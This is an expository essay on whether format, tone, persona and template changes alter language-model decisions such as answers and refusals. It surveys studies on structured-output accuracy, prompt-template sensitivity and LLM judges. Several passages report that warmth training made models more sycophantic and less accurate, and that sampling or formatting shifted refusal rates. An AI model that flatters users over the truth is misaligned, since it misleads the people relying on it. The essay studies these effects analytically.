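# Can presentation-only changes to model outputs ever be behaviorally neutral?

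## What counts as a presentation-only change, and what neutral would mean

Developers who build products on large language models often change how the models' answers look or sound. They may ask for JSON (a format of named fields that other software can read) instead of prose, give the assistant a warmer voice, or reword the fixed text around each question. Such a change is presentation-only if its makers intend it to affect how an answer is delivered (format, tone, voice, layout) but not what the model answers. Because this definition rests on intent, a presentation-only change may still alter the answers.

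OpenAI has published replies to the question "Could I teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket?" in several of the "personalities" that ChatGPT users can select. The company says these personalities change style and tone but don't affect the assistant's abilities or safety rules. The Efficient reply, which is close to plain prose, begins "Possible but limited." The Friendly reply begins "You could try", and the Candid one begins "Short answer: not really". If a program needs the reply in JSON, with one field that can hold only true or false, the model has to choose one, even though the plain reply left the answer open.

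Whether the voices gave the same answer depends on what the reader wanted to know. Someone curious about raccoons learns much the same from every voice, that raccoons have clever paws but don't really play tennis. But someone who wants a yes or a no gets a qualified yes from Efficient and a qualified no from Candid. Any comparison therefore has to start by naming the decision, the part of a reply that settles something: the answer chosen, the action taken, or whether the model refuses.

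OpenAI's samples give one reply per voice, which is too few to attribute any difference to the voice. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked a simpler question repeatedly. When asked to name a fruit in plain chat, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both answered mango in all twenty runs. When Parikh changed the prompt only by adding a clause that requested JSON, GPT-5.6 Terra answered apple in all twenty runs, while Claude Fable 5 still answered mango in nineteen of twenty. Both fruits are correct answers, but the format request changed which one GPT-5.6 Terra gave.

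### How a model writes a reply

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), which uses a vocabulary cut down for teaching, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Software then picks one of the tokens. If it picks "all", that word is added to the context and the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" has 0.77.

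The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Everything in the model's context affects the tokens that follow, and a greeting, an opening bracket or a heading is part of that context just as the user's question is. The model can add tokens but cannot remove those it has already written.

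Sampling means picking the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Temperature is a number that controls how random the pick is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and 10 brings all four words close to 0.25 each. Greedy decoding means always picking the most likely token, which is the limit of sampling as temperature falls to zero.

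So a model has a probability of each decision rather than one fixed decision. The probability of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that refuse. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same treatment (refusal, partial answer or full answer) in all twenty runs. At temperature zero the figure was still 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and to errors by the model that labelled the replies. Comparing one reply in the old style with one in the new is therefore weak evidence about whether the change in style affected the model's decisions.

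Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer. It enters the context like any other text, so the answer depends on it too.

### Four places where presentation can change

Presentation changes are safest when made to finished text. Once the model has stopped writing, an ordinary program can wrap the answer "mango" in a JSON field, turn asterisks into bold type or strip out emoji. The program cannot change what the model has already decided unless it garbles the answer while copying. Two-pass formatting is meant to give the same safety by letting the model answer freely first, then putting that answer into the required format in a separate step. An ordinary program can do the second step without changing the answer, but a language model would be generating text again, from a new prompt, and might restate the answer wrongly.

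The decoder, the software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, acts one step earlier. Developers who need structured output, a reply in a machine-readable format such as JSON or XML, can use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format at each step of generation. The model then continues from the token the decoder allows. The blocked token may have been only decoration, or it may have been the first word of an explanation that would have led to a different answer.

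Temperature is a decoder setting too. People usually adjust it to vary wording, but it also changes decisions, such as whether to refuse a request. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the requests that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at a temperature of 2.0. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of them.

Most requests about style go into the prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin note that the software adds it silently and that the model then continues from the combined text. Their example, the 1,700-word system prompt of Claude Opus 4, gives guidance on keeping a warm tone in emotional conversations and on the length of bullet points, and also forbids help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model therefore receives instructions about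 style and substance in the same string of tokens.

A persona (a character, role, identity or tone that someone tells or trains a model to adopt) often reaches the model as prompt text. So does a template, the fixed wording, punctuation and markers into which a developer inserts each question or conversation. Sliders in a settings menu may also work by adding prompt text. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes ChatGPT's options for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji as probably an extension of custom instructions, the standing notes a user can write for the assistant.

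The last place to change presentation is in training. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it writes in a house style without being instructed to. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every probability on every topic. Anthropic's glossary lists writing style among the uses of fine-tuning and warns about effects on performance and biases. The warning has some basis. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that after training for warmth, one Llama model's refusals on a set of medical questions fell from 633 to 50, though a Mistral model's rose from 60 to 91.

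A feature that developers see as a single output setting can act in several of these places at once. The JSON setting described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* constrains the decoder and also adds a system prompt explaining the expected format, which the developer doesn't write. The constraint does not cover the model's thinking, and Anthropic deliberately lets refusals break the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a feature that combines a constraint on the decoder with training on complicated formats.

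Most presentation-only changes alter the model's input or the model itself, so calling them changes to the output is misleading. An instruction to reply in JSON is added to the input, and the model computes its probabilities afresh from the longer text. Fine-tuning for tone changes the model and keeps the input the same. In both cases the developer is comparing two different computations, and nothing in the way models generate text guarantees that they will produce the same decisions. If the decisions do agree, it is because the model has learned in training to treat the instruction as irrelevant to the decision, which may be true for one model, format and kind of question but not for another.

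*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tests the natural expectation that a format requirement is "a pure transduction that should leave task performance unchanged". The paper defines the format tax as accuracy in free-form replies minus accuracy when a format is required, so the expectation amounts to a tax of zero. It also separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of constrained decoding by running the same format-requesting prompt with constrained decoding on and off. An experiment that introduces both together can detect a loss but can't identify its source.

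### Three strengths of neutrality

P(d | x) is the probability that a model, given input *x*, produces decision *d*. A presentation change is behaviorally neutral, in the full sense, if it leaves P(d | x) unchanged for every decision and every input. The wording may differ completely, and a reply from before the change may even reach a different decision from one after it, as two replies in the same style sometimes do.

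A weaker standard requires only that the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals over a set of inputs stay the same. Developers most often check an even weaker standard, that the model gets the same score on a benchmark.

Full neutrality implies equal rates, because a rate over a set is the average of the probabilities for its members, but equal rates don't imply full neutrality. Suppose half the requests in a test set are harmful and half are harmless. Before a change, the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. Afterwards it does the opposite. The refusal rate is 50% both times, although the model now helps with everything it should decline, and all its refusals are false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. A real change of style is unlikely to do anything so extreme, but a smaller swap of the same kind would also leave the refusal rate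 unchanged.

Equal rates in turn imply an equal score, if the score depends only on those rates. Here too the reverse fails, because models with equal scores can have different rates. If each correct answer earns one point and nothing else affects the score, a model that answers 80 questions correctly and 20 wrongly scores 80, and so does a model that answers 80 correctly and refuses the other 20. The second model is much safer for a user who acts on the answers.

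Unchanged rates guarantee an unchanged score only if the categories being counted carry the information that the score uses. Suppose the right answers to two multiple-choice questions are A and B. A model that answers A then B scores two, and a model that answers B then A scores zero, even though both choose each letter half the time. We therefore have to count correct and incorrect answers rather than letters. The scoring program must also be able to find the answer in the new layout. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's finished replies to school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. The replies were identical, so even full neutrality would not have prevented the change in score.

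Singh mainly studies compression, which shrinks a model so that it takes less computing to run. Compression has nothing to do with presentation, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Among 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, and in 128 of those 145 the two versions still got different questions right. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed the same model by two methods and gave both versions 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%, which most people would call a tie. But the first version was right and the second wrong on 9.12% of the problems, and the reverse was true on 8.54%. The published difference of 0.58 percentage points is the difference between those two rates.

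A flip is a question on which the decision differs between two presentations. Flips can be common even when the overall score changes little. Lee and colleagues found that about a quarter of the answers their open models got right in free form became wrong when a format was required (25.9% with constrained decoding, 24.1% without it), while average accuracy typically fell by a few points. Some of those flips would probably have appeared on a rerun with no change in format, since sampling alone changes decisions.

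### How an opening can change the refusal rate

Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose that a model, given any request in some set, opens plainly 70% of the time and then refuses 20% of the time. The other 30% of the time it opens warmly, and then it refuses 60% of the time. Its overall refusal rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, or 32%. Out of a hundred replies:

| | Refuses | Complies | Total |
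| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain opening | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Warm opening | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Now suppose a developer wants the assistant to always sound warm, and has the software write the first few words of every reply. The model continues from those words as if it had written them, so it refuses 60% of the time. If the developer had forced the plain opening instead, the model would have refused 20% of the time. The weights and safety rules are the same in every case, but forcing the warm opening removed one of the two openings through which the model used to reach its decision.

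Suppose instead that the system draws the decision first, refusing 32% of the time, and then draws a style that depends on the decision, with a warm opening for 18 of every 32 refusals and 12 of every 68 compliant replies. A hundred replies from this system produce the same numbers in the table. But here the developer can require any style without changing the 32% refusal rate, as long as the style request doesn't reach the system until after it has drawn the decision.

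That proviso matters because an instruction to be warm in the system prompt is in the model's context from the first token, so it can change the decision even in a system that always decides before it starts on style. We can't predict the resulting rate from the table, because the original replies came from prompts without the instruction. With it, the rate could be 60%, 32%, or something else.

Since both systems produce the same table, reading old conversations cannot tell them apart. A higher refusal rate among warm replies is equally consistent with warmth leading the model to refuse and with the model softening refusals it was going to give anyway. To separate the two, someone has to set the style deliberately and count the refusals again.

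Real models fit neither system neatly. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that in chat models without a chain of thought, the refusal decision comes before the first word of the reply, whereas in some reasoning models the opening sentence of the chain of thought can settle it. The same few words may also set the tone and announce the decision, as "I'm sorry, but" does. Howard and colleagues can usually recognize a refusal from its first few tokens.

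Counting flips without a baseline would make even the system that decides first look unstable. If it draws a new decision for each version of a reply, then for a warm reply and a plain reply to the same request, one will be a refusal and the other won't about 44% of the time (2 × 0.32 × 0.68). Two plain replies would differ just as often.

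## Three views: separable, never neutral, neutral under conditions

Companies and researchers disagree about whether a change in presentation can leave a model's decisions unchanged. Some treat style and substance as separable, so a developer can change one without the other. Some argue that nothing in a model's context is mere presentation, and that every change of format or tone changes the answers at least slightly. Others expect presentation to be neutral under certain conditions, which they try to identify. Hardly anyone defends an extreme version of these views, and people who seem to contradict each other are often using stricter or looser definitions of neutrality.

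### Style and substance are separable

The clearest public statements of this view come from OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI says a personality applies to ChatGPT's conversational voice, not to everything ChatGPT writes. If a user who has selected Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, the code should be as clear and functional as usual, with none of Friendly's chattiness. *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, which covers the separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, tells users they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". OpenAI says turning warmth down should make the tone more neutral without changing the reply's length or completeness, but it doesn't promise this for turning warmth up.

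When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it renamed two personalities (Listener became Friendly and Robot became Efficient) and added three more. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that people have "strong and varied preferences" about how ChatGPT should respond. That reason is sensible if models can change their tone without changing the substance, as a good doctor does when giving the same diagnosis gently to one patient and bluntly to another.

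OpenAI has also tested the assumption. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that all the personalities launched with GPT-5 "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy". Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated belief because the user holds it. When OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, it announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a user who copied the announcement into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum.

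All of these statements are weaker than full neutrality. A model that can answer a question in every voice may still answer it correctly less often in one of them. Two personalities can meet the same minimum standard with different rates of sycophancy. Individual answers can flip even when the average stays the same. OpenAI is claiming nearly equal rates on the behaviors it chose to test.

Its descriptions of the personalities also go a little beyond style. Users can expect Friendly to bring up trade-offs and sometimes ask a clarifying question, and Candid to warn about risks and gaps. The sample replies for the warmth setting differ in content too. Both give job interview tips, but only the less warm one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics.

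Training meant for one personality can also affect replies in the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which began with GPT-5.1, partly to training for a personality called Nerdy. That training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI shut the personality off in March 2026. The goblin mentions were a matter of style, so the episode doesn't refute OpenAI's claims about capabilities and safety rules.

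Builders of structured-output tools rely on a stronger assumption, usually without stating it. Lee and colleagues, who reject it, describe an "implicit contract" under which enforcing a syntax should be invisible to the model's reasoning. That amounts to full neutrality. There is a reasonable argument for this. Imagine an ideal constraint that discards every reply that breaks the format and keeps the rest in their original proportions:

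P(reply | format enforced) = P(reply) / P(valid), for every valid reply

If one valid reply was three times as likely as another before, it still is. The constraint adds no preference of its own.

Even this ideal constraint changes decisions, though, unless the model is equally likely to write a valid reply whatever it decides. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses 20% of requests, and that 90% of its compliant replies but only 10% of its refusals are valid JSON. Valid replies are then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the total, and valid refusals are 0.02. Enforcing the format therefore cuts the refusal rate from 20% to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%. Lee and colleagues explain that real constrained decoding also falls short of the ideal because it doesn't check where the tokens it allows will lead.

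The separable view has experimental support. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) cites a causal analysis in which Yuan and colleagues found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This suggests that some earlier reports of harm came from other differences between the prompts.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known theoretical form to the idea that style is a thin layer over a model's knowledge. Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, it learns to behave as an assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called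 this the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean post-training.

If post-training mostly teaches style, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough. So they fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and they wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts were diverse, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts and judged its reply as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

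*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that this evaluation mostly covered chat, where a model can do well through cosmetic changes. In its experiments, gains in style leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more post-training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a method for isolating the superficial part of what post-training teaches and adding only that part to a base model, which has only been pretrained. The superficial part accounted for much of the difference between the base and finished models, especially on safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

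Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argued that the two sides lacked a shared definition, and offered one. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The program may also have access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, is at least δ }

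The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Any fine-tuning examples, new parameters or prompts count toward the program's length, so three older arguments for the hypothesis can be compared by the same measure. No one can compute the length of the shortest possible program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that achieved strong results on some tasks. Reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. Zhou and colleagues were therefore largely right that the abilities come from pretraining, but post-training makes them much more accessible.

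None of this settles whether presentation is neutral. The hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from and how much information it takes to bring them out, but even a tiny amount of information, such as the sixteen-character instruction "Always answer no", can change every decision.

Refusals make it especially hard to argue from the hypothesis to neutrality. Only 13 of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malevolent, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. This suggests that a few examples can strongly affect what a model refuses. If style and refusals are both shallow and learned in the same stage of training, retraining one may well change the other.

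### No change is neutral

The phrase "subdistribution of formats" also hints at the opposite view. A model learns from text written by people, who don't choose formats and tones at random. A database entry is usually a standard value, and a message that comforts a friend usually avoids contradicting them. A register, the style of language that suits a situation, therefore carries expectations about what people say in it. Since the register is part of the model's context, changing it can bring the new register's expectations into the answer.

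We can write the argument as a weighted average. Let *s* be the style and *k* the kind of situation that the conversation resembles, such as a friend giving comfort or an examiner marking an answer:

P(d | x, s) = Σₖ P(k | x, s) × P(d | x, s, k)

Suppose a user states a false belief. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, friends correct such beliefs 60% of the time and examiners 95%, regardless of style. With a plain prompt, the model gives the two situations equal weight, so it corrects the user 77.5% of the time. If a request for warmth raises the weight on the friend to 80%, the rate falls to 67%, even though nobody asked for less accuracy. The request would not change the rate if friends and examiners corrected people equally often, or if it left the weights alone. The argument therefore predicts large effects where register and content go together in human writing, and small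 effects elsewhere.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the journal version of the 2025 warmth study, draw on research into how people soften hard truths and tell white lies to preserve bonds and avoid conflict. They expected warm language to occur alongside this behavior in training text, so that training a model to sound warmer would also make it less accurate, especially where accuracy means contradicting the user. They cite OpenAI's help page among recent efforts that implicitly assume warmth can be changed without affecting accuracy. Five models made more errors after warmth training, and the researchers concluded that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default".

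The words "by default" matter because Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method of making a model warm will have this effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. As a second possible cause, they note that companies often train models on human ratings, and raters may reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. In that case, some of the link between tone and accuracy would come from post-training rather than from the way people write.

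Parikh weighs a similar pair of causes for JSON's effect on questions with many acceptable answers. Models may have learned in pretraining that text in a data field is the standard value, or training in the use of software tools may have given them a habit of answering conventionally whenever they reply in JSON. Parikh leans toward tool training because the range of answers narrowed in JSON and XML, which developers train models to write, but not reliably in YAML and CSV, which models mostly just read. On this account, a model's character is "indexed to the channel it is asked through", so there is no single character that a format reveals or hides. Parikh doesn't think this matters when a task has one correct value, such as extracting a date from a document. Some models in the study also largely kept their answers in every format.

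Neither paper, then, claims that presentation is never neutral. The strict claim denies full neutrality, so one counterexample is enough to prove it for a given model and change. The fruit question is a counterexample for GPT-5.6 Terra and a request for JSON. Proving that presentation is never neutral would require a counterexample for every model and every change, and no experiment can cover them all.

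Small effects are also very hard to detect. If a change raises a refusal rate from 32% to 33%, an experimenter needs about 34,000 replies in each style for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise of a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 340 million. Someone who holds the strict view can always suppose that there is an effect too small to detect, and a developer can fairly reply that an effect so small doesn't matter. The strict view can also hold even if both styles have equal rates and equal scores.

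### Neutral under conditions

Those who take the conditional view accept that every token affects later tokens, and look for conditions under which that effect doesn't change the model's decision.

Lee and colleagues recommend separating reasoning from formatting, so that the model decides before the format comes in. With two-pass formatting, the format cannot influence the first answer, *a*, and the second pass receives *a* together with the format request *f*:

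P(d | x, f) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(d | x, a, f)

If the second pass always copies the decision in *a*, every decision keeps its first-pass probability. Lee and colleagues also recommend letting a model reason privately before it writes the formatted answer. With this method, the format request is in the context from the start, so the equation doesn't guarantee that the probabilities stay the same. The evidence for the method is their finding that it recovered most of the lost accuracy on reasoning tasks.

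Fan's view is that formatting is neutral when the model has spare capacity. To write valid JSON, a model must track nested brackets, field order, value types and escaped quotation marks through the same token-by-token process it uses to reason. On an easy task, it can do both. Near the limit of its ability, formatting crowds out reasoning steps. Well beyond that limit, the format stops mattering because the model fails most of the problems anyway. Fan considers structured output safe when a model gets more than 90% of a task right without it. For weaker models on hard tasks, Fan advises "think first, format later".

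This explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a model lacked spare capacity were that the format hurt it. Accuracy in free-form replies isn't a good enough measure of spare capacity, since two Claude models with almost equal scores on hard mathematics reacted very differently to JSON. So Fan also counted the tokens each model used when answering freely. On problems that both models solved, the one that JSON harmed typically used about seven times as many tokens as the other. The token count doesn't depend on the format's effect, so it could have contradicted the explanation.

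Spare capacity cannot be the full explanation, however. Naming a fruit takes almost no capacity, yet a request for JSON changed which fruit GPT-5.6 Terra named. Fan's theory covers whether a model can still reach the right answer, but not which of several right answers it chooses.

Training may also make decisions steadier. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that assigning demographic personas affected refusals less in more capable models, except in the newer Gemma models. They suggest that persona effects "have been overestimated" and that the choice of model and task matters more. Lee and colleagues similarly found little or no format tax in most recent closed-weight models.

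But neither team observed the training that might explain these results. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the closed models' robustness comes from practice with structured output, post-training in general or scale, and they ask whether developers of open models should train for it deliberately. Refusal results are also harder to interpret. A model that never refuses treats all personas alike, so gaps between personas can shrink simply because refusals have become rare.

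Researchers also disagree about which part of a format requirement causes the harm. Lee and colleagues mostly blame the request in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON did little harm and that enforcing a grammar in the decoder caused most of the loss, though the amount varied by model. If that is right, a developer who only asks for JSON risks less harm than Lee and colleagues suggest.

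When these researchers find no effect, they usually mean equal scores or rates. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 500 very hard mathematics problems and found that JSON changed its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But the model solved 41 problems only in free form and 40 others only in JSON. Fan treats these flips as symmetric noise, which they may be, but the result establishes only equal scores. Of the proposed conditions, only deciding first and then formatting the answer faithfully in a second pass could guarantee full neutrality.

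### What each view predicts

None of these authors discusses every kind of presentation change, so some of the predictions below extend an argument to cases its supporters didn't consider. The separable column gives that view in its strongest form, which tool builders assume but which goes further than OpenAI does. The middle column gives the strict view, which goes further than Parikh or Ibrahim and colleagues do.

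| Change | Separable | Never neutral | Neutral under conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | Answers stay the same, and any change in score comes from the way a program extracts them | Some answers flip, mostly where the model was close to undecided | Flips are rare on easy questions and in models that trained on varied templates |
| Structured formats | No format tax, whether developers request the format or enforce it | Some answers change, even if average accuracy doesn't | A tax for models near their limits, and little or none for models that have spare capacity or reason freely first |
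| Open choices | The same answers, equally often | Choices move toward what is usual in the new register | Choices hold if the model decides first or has learned to keep them steady, but spare capacity doesn't help |
| Order of reasoning and answer | No difference | Whatever comes first influences what follows | Order matters only if the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer |
| Personas | Equal accuracy and refusals in every voice | Each persona brings in the behavior of similar speakers in the training text | Effects shrink in models that have learned to hold decisions steady |
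| Training for tone | Only the wording changes | Decisions that go with the tone in human writing change too, such as whether to correct a user | Decisions hold if the training examples include cases where tone and accuracy conflict, and accuracy wins |

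## Do template changes alter the answers, or only how they are scored?

The best-known measurements, from October 2023, suggested that models don't ignore template changes. This is evidence against the separable view, because a template change can be as small as a missing colon, and if models ignore any kind of presentation change, they should ignore this kind.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a small grammar that generates equivalent templates for a task. Each field in a template has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of options (A and B, or I and II), but it never rewords anything. For each task, the model got the same instruction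 and worked examples, in the same order, with every template.

The team ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten randomly chosen templates, and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, LLaMA-2-7B sorted short passages into four types of stereotype. It got 82.6% right when the template had no colons after "passage" and "answer", but only 4.3% with them, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Larger models and models with instruction training also showed wide spreads. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 320 templates was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

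Sclar and colleagues didn't find a rule that developers could use to choose a template, such as "leave out the colons". They tried 500 random templates on each of 31 tasks and compared the accuracies for each choice of a single feature. Capitalization almost never distinguished good templates from bad ones. The choice of separator did so more often, but the accuracies for two separators were clearly different in only 22% of tasks. They also made one small change to a template and then a second. If small changes had orderly effects, accuracy would often rise twice or fall twice. It did so about 33% of the time, which is what three accuracies in random order would give.

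Some of each spread is due to chance, since the gap between the best and worst of ten results is positive even when all ten templates are equally good. The scoring method also mattered. Of the single small changes, 11% moved accuracy by at least five points when the team ranked the probabilities of the valid answers, compared with 24% when it checked whether the written reply began with the right answer.

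### Scoring the same templates differently

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that scoring explains most of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates per benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts, varying the instructions, option labels and way of asking for an answer.

The team first used the usual rigid scoring methods. For multiple-choice questions, these compare the probabilities a model gives to the options. For most open questions, they extract an answer by fixed rules or count the words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Then the team let the models write their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, a model that decides whether each answer matches the correct one.

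On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 would mean the same order every time). On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the rigid method already recognized equivalent expressions, and rankings were about equally consistent with or without a judge. So the instability comes from crude scoring rules, and a good rule can rank models as consistently as a judge.

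For multiple-choice questions, though, the switch changed what the model had to do as well as how it was scored. Under the probability method, the model chooses a label immediately instead of writing an answer, and a template may really alter that choice without changing the written answer. The large swings would still affect software that reads label probabilities.

Scoring the same finished text in two ways avoids this ambiguity. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of models as mathematics tutors, scored each of 2,250 dialogues both by strict matching and with a judge. The judge passed 949 that strict matching failed, and the reverse happened 67 times, so the success rate was 39 points higher with the judge. Rigid scoring can therefore produce differences as large as most of those in the 2023 study.

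But individual answers still changed. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under every template or wrong under every template on only 73% of the questions. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for the much harder GPQA Diamond. Any two templates would disagree less often than all 12 do. Marking answers right or wrong also misses changes from one mistake to another. The separable view therefore fits this experiment's average accuracy well but its individual answers poorly. The gap between the two science benchmarks fits the conditional view's prediction that flips are rarer on easy questions.

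### Are judges any steadier?

A judge is a language model with its own template, so using one may only move the problem to that template. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each item came with two instructions meant to ask the same thing; one might ask whether a statement is factually correct, and the other whether it is accurate. The team ran each judge twice on each version to compare its agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeats of the same wording.

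Let *pₖ* be the probability of verdict *k* under the first wording and *qₖ* its probability under the second. Two verdicts under different wordings agree with probability Σₖ pₖqₖ. Two verdicts under the same wording agree with probability Σₖ pₖ² or Σₖ qₖ². Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

agreement across wordings − agreement with itself = −½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The change in agreement is zero only if every verdict is equally likely under both wordings, which is full neutrality for that item. For a yes-or-no verdict, it equals −(p − q)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings. Squaring makes small shifts hard to see. If rewording raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 60%, agreement falls by only one percentage point.

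Rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 points on whether statements were true, 4.5 on which of two responses was better and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant. The 5.7-point loss could mean that the chance of "yes" changed by about 24 points on every true-or-false judgment, or that about 6% of the verdicts reversed completely and the rest did not change. Agreement on ratings of a summary's coherence from one to five fell by 18.1 points, but by only 7.4 once the team reduced the ratings to high or low. After allowing for the fact that judges from the same company are not independent evidence, the team could show a loss of more than two points only for truth and coherence.

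Lenient matching can't explain these losses, because the judges had to choose from a few fixed labels. Differences in meaning between the paired instructions might explain them. No independent reviewer checked that both instructions in each of the 40 pairs called for the same judgment, and the team had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark in which one template reversed the meaning of yes and no.

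*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a smaller test with two OpenAI models. Each model judged pairs of responses to ten questions, 20 times with each of two prompts meant to be equivalent. The majority verdicts under the two prompts agreed on eight of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions. The responses were close in quality by design, so some majorities could have changed on a rerun of the same prompt.

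None of this overturns the finding about average accuracy. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instruction essentially the same for all 12 templates, so its wording could raise or lower all 12 scores together but wouldn't create a spread among them. Their judge also had an easier task because it could compare each reply with the correct answer. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave Gemma-2 the same average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, and human markers closely agreed with the judge's decisions. *JudgeSense* does show that rewording a template can change a model's decisions when the scoring tolerates little error.

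### Markers that separate the speakers

Chat models also use a template that users never see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes how a chat template turns a list of messages into one string, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Developers who download a model usually get its chat template too, but sometimes the template is the wrong one.

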